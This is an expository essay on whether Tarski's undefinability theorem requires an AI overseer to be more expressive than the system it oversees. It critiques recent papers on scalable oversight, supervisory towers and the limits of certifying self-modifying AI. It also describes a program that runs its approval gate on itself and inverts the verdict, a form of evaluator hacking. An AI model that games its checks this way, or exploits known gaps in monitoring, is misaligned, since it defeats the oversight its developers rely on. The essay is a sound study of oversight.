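# Does Tarski's metalanguage requirement imply that an AI overseer must be more expressive than the system it oversees?

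## Tarski's theorem and the argument about overseers

The logician Alfred Tarski published his undefinability theorem in 1933. Its best-known form is that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. More generally, no sufficiently rich classical language can define truth for its own sentences. Anyone who wants such a definition has to write it in a richer language, which logicians call a metalanguage.

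Tarski's theorem bears on AI safety because developers want people, or weaker AI models, to judge the output of systems more capable than the judges. If defining truth for a language always requires a richer language, one might conclude that a judge needs a more expressive language than the system it judges. Schemes that place a weak judge over a strong system would then face a logical obstacle before any engineering ones. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what Tarski proved and on what a judge has to do.

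### Object language, metalanguage and T-sentences

Tarski's *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944) explains the result informally for philosophers. The object language is the language whose sentences one calls true or false. The metalanguage is the language in which one talks about the object language and hopes to define truth for it. These are roles rather than kinds of language. When someone asks which sentences of the metalanguage are true, it becomes the object language, and the discussion requires a further metalanguage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives an example with German as the object language and English as the metalanguage: "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

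That sentence is an instance of the pattern

> X is true if and only if p

where p is a sentence of the object language (or its translation into the metalanguage) and X is a name for that sentence. Logicians call the instances T-sentences. They look trivial, and individually they are. Tarski treated each one as a partial definition of truth, since it explains what the truth of one particular sentence consists in. An acceptable truth definition for a whole language is then a single formula that implies every T-sentence for that language, and so holds of exactly the true sentences.

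For a language with only finitely many sentences $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ this is easy. Write $\ulcorner S \urcorner$ for the name of the sentence $S$, and string the partial definitions together:

$$\mathrm{True}(x) \;:=\; (x = \ulcorner S_1 \urcorner \wedge S_1) \vee \ldots \vee (x = \ulcorner S_n \urcorner \wedge S_n)$$

The formula contains only the sentences themselves, their names and a little logic. But interesting languages have infinitely many sentences, and nobody can write an infinitely long formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes the technical problem as finding one finite formula from which all the T-sentences follow.

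Tarski defined truth for many languages by first defining satisfaction, a relation between formulas and assignments of objects to variables. He needed this step because the truth of a sentence can't always be defined from the truth of its parts. The parts of "every number has a successor" include "x has a successor", which is neither true nor false until x gets a value. An assignment satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both F and G. It satisfies "for all x, G" if every assignment that differs from it at most in the value of x satisfies G. The definition has a clause like these for each way of building formulas, and a sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it.

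These clauses define satisfaction for a formula in terms of satisfaction for its parts, so they are not yet an explicit definition. To get one, the definer writes that assignment a satisfies formula F if and only if there is a relation S that obeys all the clauses and holds between a and F. This definition needs a variable that ranges over relations, or equivalently over infinite sets of numbers, but variables in the language of arithmetic range only over numbers.

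### The theorem and its proof

Tarski proved that no cleverer definition avoids that drawback, using a technique that Kurt Gödel had introduced in 1931. Gödel assigned a number to every expression of the language of arithmetic, so that a numeral can serve as the name of a sentence. We write $\ulcorner S \urcorner$ for the Gödel number of $S$. Facts about the form of expressions then become facts about numbers, and arithmetic contains formulas that define "n is the number of a sentence" and even "n is the number of a sentence provable from these axioms". Tarski wanted to know whether it also contains a formula that defines "n is the number of a true sentence".

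The proof needs one lemma, the diagonal lemma. For every formula $A(x)$ with one free variable, there is a sentence $B$ such that

$$B \leftrightarrow A(\ulcorner B \urcorner)$$

holds. In words, B is true exactly when B's own number has the property A. The construction is short. Let $d(n)$ be the result of this operation: take the formula whose number is n, put the numeral for n in place of its free variable, and write down the number of the sentence that comes out. A machine can carry this out, so arithmetic has a formula for it. Now consider the formula $A(d(x))$, which has some number k, and let $B$ be the sentence $A(d(k))$. By the definition of d, the number $d(k)$ is the number of $B$. So $B$ amounts to the claim that A holds of B's number. Sentences of this sort are diagonal sentences, and they get by without any phrase like "this very sentence".

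In its general form, the theorem covers any interpreted formal language L with three features: L has negation, each of its sentences is either true or false and never both, and it has a numbering of expressions for which the diagonal lemma holds. For such a language, there is no formula $\mathrm{True}(x)$ of L such that

$$\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner S \urcorner) \leftrightarrow S$$

holds for every sentence $S$ of L.

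To prove it, suppose there were such a formula. Since L has negation, "not True(x)" is a formula of L as well, and the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg \mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$$

This is the liar sentence. The supposed truth definition must also imply the T-sentence for $\lambda$, $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \lambda$. Together, the two equivalences imply that $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$ holds if and only if it does not hold. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

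*Naming the largest number* (2018) calls a language "selfmeta" if it can reproduce its own metalanguage, and restates Tarski's theorem as the claim that no classical language is selfmeta.

Tarski's theorem depends on each of its hypotheses. Tarski traced the liar paradox to two assumptions. The first is that a language contains names for its own sentences and its own word "true", which he called semantic closure. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He gave up semantic closure. Other logicians have kept it and changed the logic, for instance by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. A classical language can also contain truth definitions for restricted sets of its own sentences. These definitions avoid the paradox because the sets leave out the negations of some of their members.

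Under Tarski's theorem, truth for one language can still be defined in another. Second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of numbers, contains a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of ordinary arithmetic. Set theory contains such a formula for second-order arithmetic, but neither language contains one for its own true sentences.

### What "essentially richer" means

In his 1944 paper, Tarski states that a metalanguage contains a satisfactory truth definition for an object language if and only if its logical part is "essentially richer" than that of the object language. He admitted that a general, precise account of this phrase is not easy, but offered one for languages based on the theory of types. In that theory, some variables range over individuals, others over classes of individuals, others over classes of such classes, and so on. The metalanguage is essentially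 richer if it has variables of a higher type than any in the object language. The definition of satisfaction needs this higher type for its relation variable.

The condition arose because Tarski's first method could not define truth for every language he considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) recounts that in 1933 he confined himself to the theory of finite types. This was enough to define truth for languages whose variables stop at some finite type, but not for a language with variables of every finite type, because satisfaction for that language is a relation that belongs to no finite type. Tarski first proved undefinability for this language. In a postscript of 1935 he accepted stronger tools, transfinite types or set theory, in which the missing definition exists. The limit then became that there is in general no truth definition when the order of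 the metalanguage (the highest type of its variables) is no higher than that of the object language.

A metalanguage nearly always has words that its object language lacks, above all names for the object language's expressions. Tarski held that extra non-logical vocabulary does not by itself make a metalanguage essentially richer, because someone may be able to translate the new words into the old ones, as Gödel did when he replaced names of formulas with numbers. If every term of the metalanguage can be translated this way, and assertible sentences translate into assertible sentences, then a truth definition in the metalanguage also translates into the object language, where it produces the liar paradox. Knowing a lot of jargon that an AI system lacks therefore does not by itself give a judge an essentially richer language.

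Tarski himself mentioned a way to do without essential richness, which is to add "true" to the metalanguage as an undefined term and lay down axioms for it. He saw "nothing essentially wrong" with this, but he preferred definitions because a definition is as safe as the theory in which it is written, whereas axioms for a new semantic term might reintroduce the paradoxes. Logicians now use the axiomatic method routinely.

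In 1999, the philosophers David DeVidi and Graham Solomon argued against the claim that essential richness is necessary and sufficient. They held that it is false unless "essentially richer" means only "sufficient to contain a truth definition for the object language". In a 2005 reply, Greg Ray reconstructed what Tarski had meant by the phrase, identified a general result behind the claim, and held that each of DeVidi and Solomon's arguments is either moot or mistaken. Ray also found that Tarski had changed his main thesis after discovering a flaw in it.

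Most of this dispute is about whether a richer metalanguage is sufficient for defining truth, whereas the argument about overseers relies on the claim that one is necessary. DeVidi and Solomon's fallback reading still matters to that argument. If "richer" just means "contains a truth definition", then "a truth definition requires a richer language" is empty, and so is any conclusion about overseers that rests on it.

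The necessary half has its own critic. Heck (2018), in *An Error in Tarski?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, examined Tarski's step from "one can interpret the metalanguage in the object language" to "the liar reappears". Read as a claim about theories, meaning systems of axioms, the step fails. Take Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, add the word "true" as a new undefined term, and add every T-sentence for arithmetic as an axiom. The result is interpretable in Peano arithmetic itself, and no liar appears. (In a reply, Marion (2018), in *An Error in Tarski?*, pointed Heck to DeVidi and Solomon, who had shared the qualm.)

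The finite truth definition above shows roughly why. Any single proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, and arithmetic can already define truth for finitely many sentences with the list formula. So the new axioms yield no new theorems about numbers. Heck noted that Tarski was never very clear about the difference between a language and a theory. In this example, the language gains a word that the old language could not define, but the theory proves the same theorems about numbers as before.

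### Weak judges and strong systems

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a judge supervise AI systems whose work the judge could not evaluate unaided. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and also studies a nested form in which each newly trusted model then oversees a stronger one.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes debate as a sequence of alternating arguments, after which the judge decides whether the transcript proves the proposed answer.

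Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in 2018. In this method, a judge answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of a model, and combining the copies' answers. Developers can then train a new model to produce such combined answers directly, and repeat the process with this better model.

All of these put the weaker party in the judge's seat. That is the arrangement the following argument would forbid, or at least restrict:

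1. To oversee a system is to tell true from false among all the claims the system can make.
2. Telling true from false among all those claims requires a truth definition for the system's language.
3. A truth definition for a language requires an essentially richer language.
4. So the overseer must be more expressive than the system.

Only premise 3 comes from Tarski. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies his theorem to AI, but only to a system's view of itself. A system that reasons in the language of arithmetic cannot define a complete truth predicate for its own arithmetic sentences. This leaves open what an outside judge needs. Other recent arguments of this kind use different theorems, and use "stronger overseer" in different senses.

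Premise 3 holds for formal languages that meet the theorem's conditions, and for definitions as opposed to axioms. But AI models mostly answer in English. Tarski thought that the problem of defining truth has an exact meaning only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and that any solution for natural languages is approximate. English contains its own word "true" and names for its own sentences, and the judge and the model both speak it. To consider the argument at its strongest, we can instead apply it to a system that makes claims in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic.

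Even there, the step from judging to defining (premise 2) is weak. Suppose the system claims that 7919 is prime. By the T-sentence, the claim is true if and only if 7919 is prime, so the judge tries the possible divisors up to 88, finds none, and accepts the claim. The judge never uses the word "true" or a definition of it. Asserting one sentence, or a thousand sentences one at a time, requires no definition of truth, because each sentence gives the condition for its own truth.

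A truth predicate lets a judge generalize. A judge who wants to declare that everything the system proves is true cannot do so by repeating the system's sentences, because there are infinitely many of them. To state this claim, called soundness, in one sentence, the judge needs a word that applies to all true sentences of the system's language. The premise is therefore reasonable for a judge who certifies a whole system at once, but not for one who only rules on claims as they come up.

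A truth definition would not help the judge much with the ruling anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Tarski's definition "a-criterial", meaning that it specifies what truth is but provides no test for it. Applying the definition to a hard statement about all even numbers yields, after some unpacking, the same statement, and the judge still has to find out whether it is true.

If we take "all" in premise 1 literally, and the system can state every sentence of arithmetic, then the judge must accept exactly the true ones. No computer program can do this. Arithmetic can define any set that a program can list, so some formula of arithmetic would define the set of sentences the program accepts. That formula would define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

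The judge's language makes no difference to that result. A program that reasons in set theory can define arithmetical truth, but because it is a program, the set of arithmetical sentences it accepts is still definable in arithmetic. It therefore still accepts some false sentences or fails to accept some true ones. Read literally, premise 1 requires something that a richer language does not make feasible, so "get a more expressive overseer" is the wrong advice even on the argument's own terms.

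If the overseer has to judge only the claims on which someone asks for a verdict, rather than all claims, the argument no longer follows from Tarski's theorem, because truth for a finite set of sentences can be defined by listing a condition for each one. This weaker requirement is closer to what researchers in the field want. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as how to supervise accurately during training on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. That complexity is a real obstacle, but it does not come from undefinability.

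### Four readings of "more expressive"

The argument is probably appealing partly because "more expressive" is ambiguous. It can refer to a judge's language, proof strength, computing power or knowledge, but Tarski's theorem is only about language.

In the strict sense, expressive power is a property of a language and depends on what one can define in it. For example, a language for the natural numbers that has only addition cannot define the set of primes, but one that also has multiplication can define it in one line. The set of a given language's true sentences is a less familiar example of a set that one language can define and another cannot.

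The proof strength of a system concerns which statements its axioms prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the statement of its consistency as a new axiom gives a system that proves strictly more, with the same language and the same definable sets. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recounts two results about repeating such additions. Alan Turing showed that if one keeps adding consistency statements, with well-chosen steps, every true statement that some checkable property holds for all natural numbers becomes provable at some stage. Solomon Feferman later showed that iterating a stronger principle in a similar way reaches every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can choose the steps well in general. The language can stay that of arithmetic throughout, whereas in Heck's example the language grew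 and the provable facts about numbers did not.

*The Mathematical Limits of AI* (2026), published by the security company Pentera, shows how easily proof strength can be confused with expressive power. It holds that validating a system takes a stronger metasystem, whose own consistency must then be questioned, and so on without end. This resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages, but the theorem behind it is Gödel's, and the stronger metasystem could use exactly the same language as the system it validates. The argument also requires a proof of consistency, which a judge checking a single answer seldom needs.

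Computing power concerns which questions a machine can answer within given limits of time and memory. Time or memory use is "polynomial" if it grows at most like a fixed power of the input's length, and "exponential" if it may grow like 2 raised to such a power. The classes below consist of yes-or-no questions.

- A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape.
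- A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
- P is the class of questions that a machine can answer in polynomial time.
- NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE is the class of questions that a machine can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
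- EXP is the class of questions that a machine can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP is like NP with exponential limits: a "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length, which a machine can check in exponential time.

Each class from P to NEXP contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is strictly larger than P and that NEXP is strictly larger than NP.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives an example of a judge with less computing power than the system. Both receive a logical formula with 100 variables, each either true or false, and are asked whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. A judge working alone might have to try $2^{100}$ assignments, about $10^{30}$. If the system has found one that works, it can give it to the judge, who can check it quickly by plugging in the values. The judge and the system understand the same formula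 in the same language. If no assignment works, a single assignment can't prove that, and the judge needs some other kind of help.

With unlimited time and memory, an AI system and its overseer can compute the same things. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that today's AI models and their monitors all run on digital computers, so neither can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, comes closer than most to the argument about overseers. The paper argues that a supervisor fit to audit a fully general AI system must itself be fully general, and hence Turing-complete, and from this it draws a pessimistic conclusion about towers of supervisors. But this requires only that the supervisor match the system's computational power, and it applies to machines rather than languages.

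Gumbau Mezquita connects expressiveness to computational difficulty through descriptive complexity, which matches logical languages to complexity classes. On finite structures whose elements come in a fixed order, first-order logic with an added operator for recursion defines exactly the questions in P. The existential part of second-order logic defines exactly those in NP. (Gumbau Mezquita attributes this to second-order logic as a whole, which is too broad.) So in this setting a more expressive language does go with harder computations. A judge may therefore need more time or memory to evaluate sentences in such a language, but it doesn't follow that the judge needs an even more expressive language.

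Knowledge is the most ordinary of the four. Suppose an AI system has read a company's invoices and reports that one of them is dated 3 March. The judge fully understands the sentence, could prove anything the system could prove from the same premises, and has an equally fast computer, but has not seen the invoice.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) builds a theory of oversight on differences of roughly this kind. It represents each agent by how the agent sorts inputs into groups that look the same to it, and a sharper agent can tell more inputs apart. Certifying that an evaluator is sharp enough would take a sharper evaluator, which would need certifying too. This resembles Tarski's hierarchy, except that with finitely many inputs the chain of ever finer sortings ends with the one that separates every input from every other. The problem remains because the theory does not place any agent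 at that end of the chain, and each certificate comes from an evaluator that nobody has certified. An agent can rule out a supervisor that is coarser than itself. It can confirm that a supervisor is sharper only if the supervisor gives visibly different replies to two inputs that look identical to the agent, and even then it cannot tell whether those replies are right.

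## A 2026 proof that stacked AI supervisors cannot certify safety

In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita published the most direct recent argument that AI judges cannot certify a general AI system, however many are stacked. The paper targets debate and amplification, along with recursive reward modelling, in which developers train models to help people evaluate the next, more capable model. It argues that each added supervisor only moves the unverified part up a level.

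If the proof is correct, it is bad news for scalable oversight. But it relies on Rice's theorem about programs rather than Tarski's theorem about languages.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what output a program gives for each input, including whether it gives any. "Never returns a forbidden answer" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning no program can take an arbitrary program as input and always say correctly whether it has the property.

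Gumbau Mezquita models safety as a set P of functions. Program number x is safe if the function it computes, written $\varphi_x$, is in P.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed and a program that runs forever counts as unsafe, and let q be some safe program. (If running forever counts as safe, the same proof works with an unsafe q.) To find out whether a program M stops on input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs q. If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like q and is safe. If M never stops, the new program runs forever and is unsafe. The safety checker could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which contradicts Turing's result.

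*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) builds a more targeted counterexample for a gate that must approve improvements to an AI system. The candidate program runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so it is good if rejected and bad if accepted. The paper treats this as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking. The construction is closely related to the liar sentence, and it works only if the candidate can run the gate.

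Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but we can still know that a particular program is safe. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "no" will clearly never print anything else.

*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) mistakenly argues that Rice's theorem still applies when there is only one program to certify. Certifying a single program means answering a single yes-or-no question, so either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure. We may not know which, and we would want a proof to find out, but Rice's theorem does not forbid proofs about single programs.

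Gödel's theorem does show that some of those proofs cannot be derived from a given set of axioms. Consider a program that searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic and does something forbidden if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program is safe, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is. A judge can prove the program safe by using stronger axioms in the same language.

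*Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking a given proof against the rules of derivation, which is decidable, and building a single verifier for all properties, which is impossible. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover checking one output. Scalable oversight mostly involves checking single outputs, since a judge in a debate rules on one answer at a time.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds two refinements. First, the obstacle is one-sided. If a program ever does something forbidden, it does so after finitely many steps, so a judge who keeps running it will eventually confirm the violation, but no judge can confirm every case of safety. Second, a rulebook of n bits cannot certify all compliant plans of n bits. The overseer therefore has to be bigger only in the sense that its rulebook must be longer, and only if the rulebook must approve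 every compliant plan.

### The supervisory tower

Gumbau Mezquita is mainly interested in systems that rewrite themselves. A rule $\Phi$ takes the number of a program to the number of its next version. The rule must respect behaviour, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions. A program that runs forever must count as unsafe, and so must its next version. Finally, at least one safe program must have an unsafe next version. Theorem 7 of the paper is that under these conditions the set

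$$\mathrm{PRESERVE} = \{x : \varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P\}$$

is undecidable. In words, no program can tell for every x whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof is one application of Rice's theorem. Membership in the set depends only on the function that x computes, the program that runs forever is a member (unsafe before, unsafe after), and the safe program with an unsafe next version is not.

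A "supervisory tower" (Definition 8) is a sequence of systems $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$ in which $M_0$ is the AI system to control and each $M_{n+1}$ has the job of verifying P for $M_n$. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every supervisor must be Turing-complete, because it has to represent everything that the Turing-complete system below it might do. Theorem 8 also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that meets the conditions of Theorem 7. Its proof has three parts:

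- (a) Take any supervisor $M_{n+1}$. By Theorem 7, it is undecidable whether it will still supervise correctly after its next modification.
- (b) Suppose someone adds $M_{n+2}$ to certify $M_{n+1}$. The newcomer is also Turing-complete and self-modifying, so (a) applies to it as well.
- (c) A finite tower has a top supervisor that nobody certifies, and every certificate about $M_0$ depends on that supervisor. An infinite tower has no level at which the problem goes away.

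### The "Paradox of Weakness"

Gumbau Mezquita uses Proposition 3 to argue against a simpler supervisor that is easy to certify. The proposition concerns a supervisor whose verdict depends only on the system's behaviour on a set of inputs, fixed in advance, that omits at least one input. If the system's next version violates P on one omitted input but otherwise behaves exactly as before, the supervisor gives the same verdict. Corollary 7 extends this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that such a verifier can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour.

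The paper therefore presents a dilemma for scalable oversight. An overseer weaker than the system misses at least one violation, while one strong enough to detect it is itself a Turing-complete, self-modifying system that nobody can certify. The paper concludes that the range between these two "has no safe interior".

Proposition 3 is correct, but it holds mostly because of what the supervisor doesn't know about the system rather than because the supervisor is weak. A Turing-complete supervisor with unlimited time would miss the same violation if it saw the system's behaviour only on those inputs.

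Corollary 7 is wrong as stated, because a verifier can read a program's code as well as watch its behaviour. If a checker finds no loops or recursive calls in the code, it has established, without running the program, that the program stops on every one of its infinitely many inputs. Such a checker is simple and far from Turing-complete. It rejects some programs that always stop, but it never approves one that doesn't. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that makes neither kind of mistake, so the range does have an interior, which includes sound but incomplete checkers like this one.

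### Problems with the tower proof

The argument for strong supervisors also has problems. The paper calls its recurring obstacle the "Expressivity Invariant", but it requires only that a supervisor be "at least as expressive" as the system, by which it means Turing-complete. All Turing-complete machines compute the same functions, so no level of the tower is more expressive than the one below it, unlike in Tarski's hierarchy, where each metalanguage defines something that the language below it cannot.

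Mathematicians study strictly stronger machines, though nobody can build them. One example is a machine with a halting oracle, a device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program stops. Such a machine could decide whether any ordinary program ever does something forbidden.

Part (a) also applies undecidability, which is a property of an infinite set of questions, to a single question in that set. For a particular supervisor with a known update rule, there is only one such question. The paper acknowledges that a correct verifier can exist for any single system at any single time.

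Corollary 4 of the paper is meant to close this gap. It states that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even if we already know that the current one is. The paper's own example of Theorem 7 is a counterexample. In it, P is "stops on every input", and each update keeps the program's behaviour on input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. PRESERVE is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the *current* version is safe.

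The corollary does hold for some other update rules. Suppose the next version ignores its input, checks the current version's answers in order, and stops only when it finds a 0. If the current version stops on every input, the next version does too exactly when one of those answers is 0, and no program can decide in general whether one is. Whether the corollary holds therefore depends on the update rule, which developers can sometimes choose. Gumbau Mezquita later concedes that Theorem 7 may not apply to a system restricted to a small set of permitted changes, though the restriction would reduce its capacity for self-improvement.

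Part (a) has a further slip. It is supposed to be about whether $M_{n+1}$ *supervises correctly*, but it uses PRESERVE for P, the safety property that $M_{n+1}$ checks in the system below. If P is "never gives instructions for making a bomb", then Theorem 7 applied to the supervisor is about whether the supervisor itself will start giving such instructions. A supervisor could start approving everything it sees without ever giving such instructions itself.

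Repairing the proof requires replacing P with a property S, "supervises correctly", and the result depends on what S means. If S means giving the right verdict on every program, then Rice's theorem implies that no program has S. The theorem does not apply to a property that no program has, and deciding whether a program has S is easy because the answer is always "no". If S means giving the right verdict on the one system $M_n$, then S is non-trivial and Theorem 7 carries over, provided that the supervisor's update rule meets that theorem's conditions for S. Theorem 8 assumes those conditions only for P. This version of S is also weak, because a program that approves everything has it whenever $M_n$ is safe.

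If the supervisor is frozen, each version is the same as the next, so every program belongs to PRESERVE and Theorem 8 does not apply. Corollary 4 also exempts systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but the paper classifies such systems as narrow AI because they are no longer general. That is hard to accept. A universal Turing machine can run any program, though its own rules never change. By the paper's other criterion for generality, Turing-completeness, it is as general as a machine can be. A judge model can likewise stay as capable as it was when its developers froze its weights.

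The developers could also stop the supervised system after each update and examine the new version before letting it run. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this takes time and that the re-examination comes with no general guarantee. The second objection is another application of Rice's theorem.

Part (c) is right that somebody has to trust the top supervisor on other grounds. This is true of every form of checking, including a mathematician reading a proof, and it doesn't depend on undecidability.

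### Judges that may err

The paper's impossibility results mostly concern infallible certificates, but developers would often settle for a small chance of error. For any supervisor that tests a known finite set of inputs and approves a system that passes, Theorem 9 constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and violates P on all others. This construction works only if the test inputs are known in advance. If the supervisor draws them at random from a large range after the system is fixed, such a system fails almost immediately. When a system fails on at least 1% of inputs, 459 independent random tests will catch it with 99% probability.

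But random tests will almost never find the single bad input of Proposition 3. This is a serious problem if an attacker can supply that input or the system can wait for it, though it matters little if the input is as unlikely as any other.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, every impossibility result for perfect safety also holds when one allows a small error. Random testing is a counterexample to any unrestricted version of this claim. A judge needs $2^{100}$ tests to confirm by testing alone that a system with 100-bit inputs never fails, but only 459 random tests to confirm with 99% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of inputs.

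Limiting the number of steps to be checked also helps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves, by a reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will ever violate its requirements. If the verifier looks only at a fixed number of interaction steps, the check becomes efficient, with a running time polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, where ε and δ bound the error.

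Sampling can still be useful to an evaluator despite Theorem 6.6 of *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), which states that no rule based on n sampled tasks can tell, for every distribution of tasks, whether a system meets a standard of general competence with a worst-case error below one half. The proof compares a distribution on which the system meets the standard with one that mixes in a failing task slightly more often than the standard tolerates. If the standard tolerates 1% failures and the system has none under the original distribution, 1,000 samples from the mixture will contain a failure with probability above 99.99%, so the evaluator can easily tell the two apart. A sample of that size can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.99% from one of 1.01%, but few evaluators need to make that distinction.

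Some of the difficulty remains. For every calibrated verifier that always terminates, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) constructs a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the verifier always abstains. The program runs the verifier on its own code, much like the candidate that runs its own gate. The verifier makes no false claim, but it fails to certify something that people can prove.

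*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* averages over programs instead. It proves that, in one standard model, a fast procedure decides the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. This works because nearly every random program in that model runs off the end of its tape before it repeats a state. Trained AI systems are not random programs, so the result is of little help to a judge.

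### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, and make sure the result always halts, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs have L bits, one could in principle check all $2^L$ of them. An agent that calls a network in a loop may run forever, so Melo and colleagues would add a step counter or another mechanism that forces it into a final state.

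The paper acknowledges that checking $2^L$ inputs is infeasible in practice and favors a filter. A judge function evaluates each input together with its output, and if the pair fails, the system returns a harmless default answer. The combined system satisfies the judge function on every input, although nobody has verified the network inside it. The hard part is writing a judge function that captures what people want.

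Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations among them, and it can represent a computer's memory or the record of a run. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in all finite structures. For each Turing machine, one can write a sentence describing a run, laid out as a grid of times and tape positions, that starts correctly, follows the machine's rules and halts. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. A program can find such a structure, if one exists, by trying them all in order of size. But no program can recognise every sentence that is true in no finite structure, because combining it with this search would solve the halting problem.

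The paper concludes that one can certify a system on any single finite hardware configuration, but not on all of them at once. It says a self-modifying system needs a guarantee that covers all of them, because its next modification might produce any configuration.

That would follow if the hardware could grow without limit. On a computer with M bits of memory, every version a system can rewrite itself into is one of $2^M$ memory states, so one finite structure covers them all. If developers have to approve each hardware upgrade, they face a series of finite questions. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a general procedure, but many individual sentences that are true in all finite structures have short proofs.

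The paper's stronger point is that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case. But this does not apply to the filter, which never checks the whole system. The paper discusses monitors of this kind under the name "shielding". Its objection is that the agent loses useful actions that the monitor's language cannot express, which makes shielding restrictive but not impossible.

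A supervisor needs only about twice a finite machine's memory to learn whether the machine, once started, ever reaches a forbidden state. Melo and colleagues write instead that verifying a property of a finite computer would take a much larger computer, whose verification would take a larger one still, and so on. But a supervisor can simulate a machine with M bits of memory using about M bits, and count its steps with M more. After $2^M$ steps the machine has either stopped or begun to repeat itself, so the supervisor can stop checking. The time required is astronomical, but that calls for more computing power, not a richer language. Their own proposal is meant to avoid this kind of brute-force check on arbitrary machines.

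### Three papers that invoke Gödel or Tarski

Three other recent papers apply classical theorems of logic to AI. Two of them cite Tarski's theorem by name, but none of the three uses it in its main proof.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) states Tarski's theorem correctly and lists it among the reasons why ever larger AI systems always leave some logical tasks unsolved. The proof of that result (Theorem 6) needs only J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which supplies a sentence that the system's axioms neither prove nor refute. This is a limit on proof strength, so a later system with more axioms in the same language may well settle the sentence, though it will then have an unsettled sentence of its own.

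*The Relativity of AGI* comes closer in wording. Its Theorem 7.1 applies Rice's theorem to the property of being an AGI. Rice's theorem concerns all programs, so it does not automatically apply to Majumdar's agents, which must all stay within a fixed resource budget. Proposition 7.1, which the paper calls "Tarski-style", states that no sound theory has a formula that is provable of exactly the agents that are AGIs. To prove this, the paper assumes such a formula exists and claims that searching for proofs of it and of its negation for each agent would decide which agents are AGIs.

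That argument from undecidability has a gap, because an undecidable property can still be definable. For example, whether a program halts is undecidable, but arithmetic has a formula for it, and Peano arithmetic proves the formula for exactly the programs that halt. For a program that runs forever, the search may find a proof of neither the formula nor its negation, and so never give an answer. We can therefore infer little from results like Rice's about how expressive a judge's language must be.

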